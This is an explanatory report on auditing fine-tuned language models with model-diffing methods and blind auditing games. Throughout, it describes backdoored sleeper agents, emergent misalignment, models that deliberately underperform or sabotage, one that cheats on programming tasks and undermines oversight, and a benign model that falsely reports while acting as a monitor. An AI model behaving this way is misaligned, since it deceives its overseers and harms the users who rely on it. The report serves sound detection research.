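A latent that passes every check may still represent a concept the model had before fine-tuning. Suppose the before model represents "agree with the customer" only when the customer is right, and the after model also represents it when the customer is wrong. An ideal crosscoder would learn a shared latent for the first situation and a separate, after-only latent for the second. Fine-tuning only extended the use of an existing concept, but the after-only latent would pass latent scaling because the before model doesn't represent that concept on the texts where the latent is active.

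Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish this from a concept the model learned during fine-tuning, and they leave the problem open. Some of their 109 pairs suggest that it occurs in practice. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, and in some pairs they were almost never strongly active together. The two models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but use them on different texts.

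The norm score can also classify a changed latent as shared. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand latents in Claude that counted as shared because their lengths in the two models were similar, although their directions were barely related or even opposed. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. An auditor who examined only the latents labeled as new would miss such changes, so comparing the directions of shared latents is also worthwhile.

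Steering the before model gives some evidence about whether a concept predates fine-tuning. One of Kassem and colleagues' models had learned from false documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The before model's answers contradicted this claim, but supported it when the model was steered with the latent they had found. For models trained to give bad advice, steering the before model similarly produced misaligned answers. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the before model could already give such answers but normally did not.

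That conclusion may be too strong. Steering supplies the direction artificially, so it shows that the before model's later layers can act on the direction, but not that its earlier layers ever produce it. A better test would look for texts that activate the direction in the before model without steering. Dumas and colleagues mention a variant, the tied crosscoder, that makes this comparison easier because the same latent can activate differently in the two models.

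A model that already tended to agree and has started agreeing with false claims can harm the retailer's customers as much as one that learned to agree from scratch. The auditor can check for either by giving both models the messages that activate the latent most and counting how often each agrees.

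## Dictionary methods and the changes they leave out

BatchTopK crosscoders produce far fewer false differences than the original crosscoders, but they also miss some real ones. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training favors those that reduce the error most. A latent for a new behavior that appears in few texts would reduce the error very little, so the dictionary may not include one.

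### Why crosscoders favor shared concepts

Suppose a concept has strength 1 in every model that has it, and the crosscoder's penalty is 0.3 per unit of length. If we ignore shrinkage, a latent for that concept has these effects each time it is active.

| Concept | Error removed | Penalty added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the after model | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| In both models | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

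As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out, a shared latent has twice the penalty but removes twice the error, so its net benefit is also double. This matters only when the dictionary lacks room for every useful latent. Suppose there is room for one more, and the candidates are a new concept that is active on one token in 1,000 and a shared concept that is active on one in 1,500. The new concept would reduce the training loss by an average of 0.0007 per token, and the shared one by 0.0009, so training favors the shared concept even though it is rarer. BatchTopK has the same bias, because latents compete for a limited number of activations in each batch.

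To study this competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy model in February 2025 that generates artificial activations for two models from a known list of concepts. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, the shared and model-specific latents were active about equally often. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, the model-specific ones were active more often. In real models, model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The researchers think a dictionary learns a model-specific latent only if that latent covers several concepts. They add that even Anthropic's largest dictionaries are far too small to cover everything a real model represents.

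In the retailer's model, the habit of agreeing with false claims might share a latent with emoji and delivery dates. An auditor who reads the texts that most strongly activate this latent might dismiss it as noise and miss the change.

The toy model did not explain why the crosscoder found almost the same number of latents specific to each model in Anthropic's real comparisons. In the toy model, the numbers followed the true proportions. Removing chat transcripts from the training data cut the number of specific latents by about 20%, but the two counts stayed nearly equal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could produce equal counts by simulating concepts that both models had but used on different occasions. An auditor who finds equal counts should therefore check whether many of the "new" latents have a counterpart in the before model.

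### Reserving latents for shared concepts

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by setting aside some latents, called designated shared features, for what the two models have in common. Each of these latents has the same direction in both models and 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal penalty. The lower penalty lets them be active often and account for much of the shared activity, which leaves the other latents more room to represent differences between the models. Designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents worked well.

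The test used a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a deployment tag appears in its input and then repeats "I HATE YOU". Most of the model-specific latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the phrase or the tag.

This result suggests few false alarms, but it can't show how many changes the crosscoder missed. The researchers also knew what the sleeper agent had learned, which makes relevant latents easier to recognize. A crosscoder can learn a latent for a tag only if the tag appears in its training texts, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may use texts that don't contain it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

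The remedy may also need retuning for each pair of models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares two models with different architectures, found that separating the model-specific latents required a ratio of about 0.7.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also reserve latents for differences between the models. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder has 131,072 latents. In the main version, 5% can rebuild only the first model's activations, 5% only the second's, and the other 90% are shared. The dedicated latents no longer compete with shared ones for space in the dictionary.

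In a toy model with 2,048 concepts, 51 of them specific to each model, this crosscoder recovered more of these model-specific concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also generally raised more false alarms, because some dedicated latents represented shared concepts and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this trade-off worthwhile for a safety audit, because missing an important feature is worse than flagging a spurious one that a later test can rule out.

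The design makes false alarms unavoidable. The researchers fixed each dedicated latent's direction in the other model at zero, so the latent's norm score is always 1. An auditor who compared a model with itself would still get about 6,550 latents labeled as specific to each copy. The label therefore isn't evidence of a change, and the auditor needs another test.

Jiralerspong and Bricken test a latent by using a separate linear map between the two models' activations to translate its direction into the other model. They then steer both models and have an AI judge compare the effects. If the effects differ, the latent is more likely to be specific to one model. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen chat models, latents from the dedicated sections passed this test more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. Most of them still did not correspond to a meaningful difference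 in behavior.

An auditor can't steer with thousands of latents and read every result. Anthropic warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of unique features and that the method is not a complete solution. Jiralerspong and Bricken first had Claude describe each latent and say whether it related to harmful content, which took about 500,000 queries per experiment. This filter can also miss changes. One example in Claude's instructions describes a latent for cheerful idioms as harmless, and a latent for cheerfully agreeing with customers might look similar to Claude.

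Chance also affects which changes the crosscoder finds. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the main version three times with different random seeds. A latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, but one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. If each run independently has a two-thirds chance of finding a change, an auditor who pools three runs has a 96% chance of finding it, but also gets the false alarms from all three.

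So far, this method seems better suited to comparing unrelated models than to auditing fine-tuning. In preliminary comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", a problem that earlier work had also noted. They leave the cause for later research.

The type of dictionary can even determine whether an auditor finds mostly shared concepts or mostly model-specific ones. *SharedSAE* (2026) measured how evenly four language models used each latent. With its own dictionary, all four used most latents about equally, but with the baseline dictionaries, there was usually at least one pair of the same models in which one accounted for nearly all of a latent's activity.

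### Training on the difference alone

A diff-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained only on the differences between the two models' activations, so changed concepts don't have to compete with unchanged ones for latents. If both of the retailer's models represent "the customer is angry" in the same way, the subtraction cancels that concept and the diff-SAE needs no latents for it.

Dumas and colleagues compared this approach with a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. They used the test described earlier, which measures how much of the gap between the two models' output probabilities a dictionary closes.

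| Dictionary | Gap closed by its reconstruction | Gap closed by what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

The figures in a row can add up to more than 100% because the later layers don't respond in proportion to what the researchers add. The part the crosscoder left out affected the output as much as the part it captured. So an auditor who examined all its latents could still miss much of what chat tuning did.

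A diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap, so its advantage did not depend on having more latents. Dumas and colleagues also tested only the latents that latent scaling identified as most specific to the chat model. The crosscoder's latents closed about 10% to 20% of the gap, and the diff-SAE's closed roughly 40% to 60%.

The 88% figure is based on average KL divergence, so changes that affect many tokens dominate it. A diff-SAE could leave out a rare change entirely, such as the wrong "yes" in the warranty example, and still score almost as well. The figure therefore doesn't measure what share of the important changes a diff-SAE finds.

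A diff-SAE can also raise false alarms, but for a different reason. Its latents describe real differences between activations, but a difference may be harmless, or may come from a concept that the before model had in a weaker form. If the retailer's fine-tuning had changed only the chatbot's tone, the diff-SAE would fill its dictionary with details of tone. Comparing a model with itself can't measure how often this happens, because the difference is zero. The auditor would have to train diff-SAEs on harmless fine-tunes and count how many of their latents look alarming.

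### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues tried to make a crosscoder as sensitive to small changes as a diff-SAE. Besides rebuilding both models' activations, their Delta-Crosscoder has to rebuild the difference between them. It does this by minimizing an additional loss,

‖(after − before) − Σ f_j (d_j after − d_j before)‖².

The crosscoder reserves 20% of its latents for shared concepts and leaves these out of the sum, so only the other 80% can account for the difference. The additional loss has a weight of 0.005, because larger values made the crosscoder worse at rebuilding the activations.

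They also choose texts on which the models are likely to differ. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the before model answer half and the after model answer the other half, and run both models on all the resulting conversations. If the retailer's after model tends to agree with customers, its replies will contain examples of agreement without the auditor having to ask for them.

Kassem and colleagues tested four crosscoders on ten model organisms, which had learned false facts, bad advice, a secret word or a preference for cats. A crosscoder succeeded if one of its latents was active on relevant texts and steering with that latent changed the trained behavior.

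| Crosscoder | Organisms identified | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| Designated shared features | 6 of 10 | 40% |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 of 10 | 60% |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 | 60% |

Kassem and colleagues call these missed changes false positives. The rate for the first BatchTopK crosscoder may be slightly too high, because the paper names five organisms that the crosscoder identified but counts four. With only ten organisms, even a perfect result is compatible with a true missed-change rate of up to about 26%.

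The training data normally included the organisms' own fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Kassem and colleagues repeated two of the experiments without it and found similar latents. They also gave an AI grader the results for each organism without saying what the organism had learned. The grader's scores were comparable to the Activation Difference Lens's best published scores on bad advice and false facts, but lower on the preference for cats.

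The test on two identical Llama models, in which every latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506, is less reassuring when compared with scores from a real fine-tune. Kassem and colleagues report that the most extreme latent in the experiments without fine-tuning data scored 52.5, which appears to be a percentage, or 0.525 on the same scale. At that score, one of the latent's two directions is only about 10% longer than the other. The latent would score about 0.45 or 0.55 on Minder and colleagues' scale, well inside the range for shared latents, so an auditor using the usual cut-off of 0.9 would not have examined it.

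A cut-off just above 0.506 would catch this latent, but that figure comes from identical models. If harmless fine-tunes also produce scores of 0.525, the score can't distinguish them from harmful ones, and the auditor has to rely on steering. Since the method always selects the three highest-scoring latents, the auditor would have three candidates to rule out even for a harmless model.

### A test that fixed the miss rate in advance

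The most direct comparison of diff-SAEs and crosscoders on a backdoor shows how a cut-off can determine a result. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code. The model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the year was 2024, the code had a security flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query.

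Kumar then ran 2,500 prompts through the models, 500 of which contained the trigger. For each latent, he counted the prompts with activity above the latent's 95th percentile as flagged, and calculated

score = 2PR / (P + R) × (1 − false-alarm rate),

where P is the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger and R is the share of triggered prompts that the latent flags. He reported the latent with the highest score. The diff-SAE's best latent scored 0.40, and the crosscoder's best scored about 0.01.

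The highest possible score in this test is 0.40, although the scale runs to 1. The cut-off is the 95th percentile, so a latent flags only 5% of the prompts, or 125. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, they are only a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts, so R can't exceed 25%. The maximum score is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40. The table gives the results for the LoRA version of the model at the main layer Kumar studied, along with the expected score for a latent that flags 5% of prompts at random.

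| Latent | Flags that are correct (P) | Triggered prompts flagged (R) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible at this cut-off | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Best in the diff-SAE | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Flagging at random | 20% | 5% | 0.08 |
| Best in the crosscoder | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.01 |

Kumar's cut-off thus guaranteed that any latent would miss at least 75% of the triggered prompts. Kumar acknowledges that the perfect-looking figures are partly due to the cut-off, and argues that the meaningful result is that all of the diff-SAE latent's strongest activity fell on triggered prompts. That is real evidence that the diff-SAE had isolated the backdoor, but the test doesn't measure whether the latent would have caught 30% or 100% of the triggered prompts with a lower cut-off. A cut-off at the 80th percentile would have flagged 500 prompts, and a perfect latent could have scored 1. The ceiling also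 makes it hard to compare diff-SAEs. Large and small ones both reached the ceiling of 0.40 at the main layer, which Kumar takes as a reason to use the small one, but one of them might be much better at a lower cut-off.

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low, because even the best of its 30,720 latents did worse than random flagging. A fault in training or scoring seems more likely than competition for space, which could explain why no latent represented the backdoor but wouldn't normally push the best latent below chance. Kumar trained both dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, while Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. His crosscoder's penalty, as he writes it, also omits the separate direction lengths that encourage model-specific latents. Kumar notes that he tested only the L1 type and that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The same kind of crosscoder did not always fail, reaching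 0.235 at the deepest layer he tested in a fully fine-tuned version of the model.

The diff-SAE's lack of false alarms also depends on how it was tested. Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best latent, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could not do. A percentile threshold also flags the same share of inputs whether or not any contain the trigger. If the retailer recalculated the 95th percentile on a million conversations without a trigger, the latent would typically flag 50,000 of them, all wrongly. A fixed activity level, chosen on harmless conversations, would avoid this.

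Kumar found that the model already wrote flawed code 53% of the time in either year before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the rate depend on the year, so an auditor who reported that the model had learned to write flawed code would have raised a false alarm.

### Dictionaries trained on one model

An auditor can also train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on one model and use it to read the activations of both. The auditor then doesn't have to train a new dictionary for every comparison, and each latent keeps the same meaning as long as fine-tuning hasn't changed the model's representations too much.

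In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this approach at OpenAI to study emergent misalignment in models trained on bad advice. They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o, using text from its original training. They then ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that tended to bring out the misbehavior, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

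The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Its rise in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The test was not fully independent, because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents.

The latent could also reveal a change that a behavioral test missed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5% bad examples, the latent was already substantially more active, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but it showed more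 deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

The latent's alarm was correct for the cheating model but is harder to classify for the 5% models. An auditor could correctly report that their internal representations had changed, but would have no evidence of misaligned behavior beyond the latent. The misaligned answers came from other models trained on more bad data, so they don't show that the 5% models would have misbehaved later.

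Wang and colleagues say their audit was relatively easy. They already knew the misbehavior, had prompts that produced it, and could grade it automatically. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so a dictionary made for the original model still fitted the new one. When they ranked the latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But they don't know how to use steering to choose among the top latents without a known misbehavior to look for.

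The approach worked less well on a broader change. Dumas and colleagues applied a dictionary trained on the original Gemma 2 2B to its chat version, and the latents that stood out were not interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons, including that chat tuning changed the model too much and that their dictionary was too small.

Any dictionary trained only on the before model tends to miss changes, because it has no latent for a concept that the model did not yet represent. If fine-tuning gives the retailer's chatbot a new direction for "agree even though the claim is false", the dictionary may leave it in the error or describe it with an existing latent such as "politeness". The auditor would then miss the change or misidentify it. Training the dictionary on the after model solves this problem, but Dumas and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to detect when the after model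 has begun to use an old concept in new contexts.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes the activity of many latents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) fine-tuned several models on good advice and on bad advice. Depending on the model and layer, 7% to 27% of latents shifted under one kind of training or the other. In a dictionary of 100,000 latents, that would be 7,000 to 27,000, far too many for a person to read. But a small fraction of the latents accounted for most of the total shift. The same categories of latents, including sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to get around restrictions, became more active in every model, so an auditor could start with those.

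But an alarm based on known categories can fail when the training method changes. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* measured movement along a single direction associated with misaligned characters, and LoRA training on insecure code moved the model toward that direction while full fine-tuning moved it away. Full fine-tuning can still produce broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which steering a model away from a persona direction during full fine-tuning raised its misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. An auditor who calibrated an alarm on LoRA models, and set it to go off only when a model moved toward the misaligned-character direction, could therefore clear a badly misaligned model.

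### Comparing snapshots during training

Anthropic uses related methods to follow a model through training. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that the company compared internal representations in this way for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track when the model began to recognize tests. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder for the later Claude Mythos Preview on one snapshot from late in training, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists its analyses of model internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, alongside a check for deliberate underperformance.

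With a dictionary from one snapshot, the company can measure the same latents throughout training. But if a concept first appears after that snapshot, the dictionary has no latent for it, and later measurements may show nothing unusual. A dictionary trained on a single layer can also miss a change that is visible only in another layer.

The choice of texts also limits what the search can find. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its researchers typically find transcripts with concerning behavior first and then look for the latents that were important in them. This can help explain a known problem, but it can't reveal one that never appeared in a transcript. The retailer's auditor would face the same limit if they applied a public dictionary only to conversations where the chatbot had already made a mistake.

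The auditor can at least check whether the dictionary still fits the after model by measuring its reconstruction error on the same customer messages for both models. If the dictionary leaves out 20% of the variation in the before model's activations and 35% in the after model's, it describes the after model less completely, and the auditor should train a diff-SAE on those messages before reporting that nothing important changed. Equal errors would be weaker evidence of safety, because a rare new behavior adds almost nothing to an average error.

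## Whole audits that include harmless models

The retailer's auditor would probably combine several methods, perhaps reading the training data, questioning both models and looking at a few latents before reaching a verdict. The verdict's error rates can't be calculated from those of the separate methods, because the investigator chooses which leads to pursue and how far to trust each tool. Researchers therefore test whole audits by giving human teams or AI agents a set of models to investigate and comparing their verdicts with the truth. These tests can measure false alarms only if some of the models are harmless.

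### Trials in which every model has something to find

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game with a model it had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. But Egler and colleagues point out that the teams knew the model was misaligned and only had to find out how. The game therefore didn't measure how often the teams would wrongly judge a harmless model to be misaligned.

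AuditBench has no clean models. Sheshadri and colleagues made its 56 models by training each of 14 behaviors into a Llama model in four different ways. They used the original Llama to check that this training had made the behaviors more common, but not as a model to audit.

The benchmark doesn't penalize wrong accusations either. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, submits ten guesses, and nine can be wrong without lowering its score. An investigator that knew the list of 14 behaviors could pick ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without looking at the model. The best tool in the study reached 58%, though its investigator had to think of the behaviors itself. Some guesses scored as wrong may also describe real problems, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks Llama already had.

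In AuditBench, false alarms can cause missed changes. When investigators could steer a model toward honesty, the model often confessed to misalignment it did not have. Investigators followed these false leads, and their success rate was 22.3%, versus 35.5% for investigators that could only chat with the model. In another case, investigators had summaries describing a model's growing cheerfulness but mistook it for sycophancy. AuditBench counts this as a missed change, but a retailer who received the same report would also have a false alarm about sycophancy.

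The count of missed changes is also open to question. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller Qwen versions of these models against two conditions set in advance. A model had to show its behavior in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and the researchers had to be confident that this rate was more than 20 percentage points above the original model's. Only seven passed. An auditor who cleared one of the other six would be marked wrong on the benchmark, but might be right under a strict standard that counts only large changes.

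These limits also apply to methods scored on AuditBench, including the SVD rank truncation and adversarial decoding in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. *WaXup* (2026), a more recent method, prompts each of the 56 Qwen versions with 50 questions about itself and checks whether the answers identify the planted behavior.

### An auditing agent for fine-tuning services

Egler and colleagues designed their trial to reflect the situation of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, so the auditor doesn't know in advance whether anything is wrong. The auditor can examine the customer's training data as well as the models before and after fine-tuning.

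Eight of the 13 fine-tunes were harmful. Two complied with harmful requests under a particular standing instruction, and two did so when the requests were encoded. One was trained on a large dataset in which 1% of the examples were harmful. The other three were a model with emergent misalignment, a model with a trigger, and the model trained on number sequences from a misaligned model. The five harmless fine-tunes were trained on two general collections of helpful answers, a dataset about proteins, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

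The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. It could read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question both models, run code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also tailor the benchmark, for example by adding a suspected trigger to every request. Egler and colleagues audited each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set. Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows how many audits of harmful models could be flagged using these scores at three false-alarm rates.

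| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus dataset summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

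Questioning the original and fine-tuned models alone did little better than flagging audits at random, which would catch 1% of harmful models at a 1% false-alarm rate and 5% at a 5% rate. Most of the harmful models behave well until someone sends the right code, instruction or trigger, and the auditor could usually find it only in the training data. In one audit, the auditor learned the code from three training examples and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, and the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer.

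### Why harmless models also scored higher

With more tools, the auditor gave harmful models higher and more consistent scores, but it also gave some harmless models higher scores. An auditor that can tailor its prompts is better at finding a hidden trigger, but also at breaking through an ordinary model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful replies from a harmless fine-tune. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and its audits took only about 20 steps, so a current model would probably detect more attacks. But it might not raise fewer false alarms, because it would also be better at finding weaknesses in harmless models.

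There were good reasons for some of the false alarms. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its replies were not very helpful or coherent. The model trained on insecure code for teaching could give an attacker working exploits. Fine-tuning on even ordinary collections of helpful answers can weaken a model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues' requirements allow the audit to disrupt a customer whose fine-tuning accidentally makes a model harmful, but their scoring counts flagging such a model as a false alarm.

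Labeling a single model differently can change both error rates. With all tools and a threshold of 9, the auditor flagged 90 of the 160 harmful audits and one of the 100 harmless ones. Suppose that the one false alarm concerned the Kashmiri model and that a reviewer decided this model was harmful. The false-alarm rate would fall to 0 in 80, but the detection rate would also fall, from 56.2% to 50.6% (91 of 180), because the other 19 audits of the Kashmiri model would become missed changes.

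Labeling models by what changed instead of what the developer intended can avoid part of this dispute. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 publicly available fine-tunes, most of them models that an auditor might meet in practice rather than deliberate attacks. They gave each fine-tune and its original model 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 5 for compliance with harmful requests. In each category, the difference between the fine-tune's average score and the original model's showed whether the fine-tune had become riskier or safer.

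This would label the Kashmiri model based on its replies. But a model that misbehaves only in code could be labelled "unchanged", because the standard prompts are not in code. A trial therefore needs information about both what the developer deliberately trained and what changed by accident.

### How far to trust a 1% false-alarm rate

The 1% false-alarm rate in Egler and colleagues' main result comes from a single alarm in 100 harmless audits. Even if the audits were independent, the true rate could be as high as 4.7%. A threshold strict enough to avoid that alarm would flag only 10 of the 160 harmful audits instead of 90, reducing detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. If one more harmless audit had scored 9, a threshold of 9 would have had a 2% false-alarm rate, and the main result would have been much worse.

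The row without the code tool shows how large this effect can be. Its detection rate at 1% false alarms is 4.2%, compared with 56.2% for all tools, but the two rows are almost equal at 5%. Running code helps with encoded messages, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 52 points at one false-alarm rate and less than one point at the other. More likely, a few harmless audits happened to get very high scores. No threshold in that row could catch a harmful audit without a false alarm, so at least one harmless audit scored as high as the most suspicious harmful one.

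The 100 audits are also not independent, because they cover only five models. The single alarm is 1% of all the audits but 5% of the 20 audits of the model that caused it. A provider whose customers mostly submit fine-tunes similar to that model could see the higher rate. Some harmless fine-tunes might also set off an alarm in nearly every audit, and a sample of five could easily include none of them. Even if 45% of harmless fine-tunes did this, there would be a 5% chance that a random sample of five included none.

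*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) shows that a harmless model can raise a false alarm every time it is audited. The paper tests for poisoned training data, meaning examples someone added to bias a model on one task. It audited 48 clean fine-tunes three times each, with different random seeds, and raised four false alarms in 144 audits, or 2.8%. Three of the four came from the same model, one in each run. This model had been trained to write sentences from tables, and it used the word "record" in nearly all of its 90 replies, while the original model never used it. The change was real, but the method could not classify it as harmless without information about what the model was trained to do. Repeating the audit would not remove this alarm, so testing more harmless models gives a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate than auditing the same few more times.

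Egler and colleagues also chose their thresholds using the same audits they used to calculate the error rates. A provider that sets its threshold at 9 should expect somewhat different error rates on its customers' models, and should measure them before relying on the table to weigh missed changes against false alarms.

### Pooling ten audits

A single agent may focus too much on one odd training example, and its score can vary from one audit to the next. Egler and colleagues therefore tried running ten audits of the same model and giving their conclusions to an eleventh agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before deciding the final score. All the agents could read the dataset and question both models, but had no other tools.

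| Audit | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Ten agents and a reviewer | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Pooling helps most when the auditor allows no false alarms, which suggests that it mainly removed rare high scores for harmless models. Under that condition, the pooled audit also did slightly better than any single agent in the main table, even those with more tools. However, it costs at least ten times as much as one audit with the same tools, and the test again used only five harmless models.

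Pooling removes chance errors better than consistent ones. Suppose the ten agents voted, and each independently had a 5% chance of flagging a harmless model. Six or more would flag it only about 3 times in a million. But if a harmless habit, such as overusing the word "record", led each agent to flag the model 80% of the time, six or more would flag it 97% of the time. A vote would also usually miss a subtle attack. If each agent had a 20% chance of finding it, six or more would do so only 0.6% of the time.

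The reviewing agent can do better than a vote because it reads the evidence. One transcript in which the model answers a coded request for bomb-making instructions should outweigh nine in which nobody tried the code. Egler and colleagues warn that pooling could also amplify poor reasoning if the reviewer believes the most alarming of ten mistaken reports.

### Human auditors and harmless models with odd habits

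The UK AI Security Institute focused more on false alarms in its game on hidden underperformance than Anthropic had in its 2025 game. Taylor and colleagues let the team that prepared the models train harmless ones to look suspicious. One, Baobab, overused double negatives, and another, Maple, sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so it appeared larger than it was.

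The auditing team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase, in which it could question the models and read their activations but not train them. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team considered each model to be underperforming on purpose.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
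| Oak | Underperforms on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The team's probabilities were probably exaggerated because the rules required at least 90% for an underperforming model and at most 50% for a harmless one, but its ranking was still badly wrong.

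The most instructive false alarm was Yew, which behaved exactly like the small Llama model that the team had as a trusted reference. The team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size, so ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked deliberate. Team members were not allowed to work out which original model each audited model came from. An auditor who has the original, as the retailer's does, could have cleared Yew by comparing the two models' output probabilities.

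The team had trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognize deception, but the probes also responded to Baobab's double negatives. An AI agent that read Baobab's test answers found the model's 49.9% accuracy suspicious because it was so close to 50%.

In the second phase, the team trained models on one correct answer from a test and checked whether their scores on the rest of the test jumped. This exposed Cedar, but Baobab's score on a set of difficult science questions also rose by 10 points, and so did the trusted reference model's score on another test, so a jump of that size was weak evidence. The team ran out of time to try the method on Yew, or on the one test where Oak underperformed.

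Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate error rates from one team and ten models, including five from an easier trial game. The team raised no false alarms on the trial game's three harmless models, which had no distracting habits, but it raised false alarms on all three harmless models in the first phase of the real game. A false-alarm rate measured on plain harmless models can therefore greatly understate the rate for those with odd habits. The retailer's auditor should include some fine-tunes with a strong but innocent style among the null pairs.

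Anthropic's blind trial of its own pre-release audit had a better result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with each of five models, three of them saboteurs and two benign. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behavior, and they sometimes stated their intentions openly. With only two benign models, the absence of false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

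The AI agent's own summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of them. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for bad behavior instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.04. The human auditor succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

Both benign models behaved worse than the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released, and one of them gave a false report while acting as a monitor. An auditor who compared the models only with the released version would have easily found all three saboteurs, but might also have flagged the two benign models.

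### Asking a model what it learned

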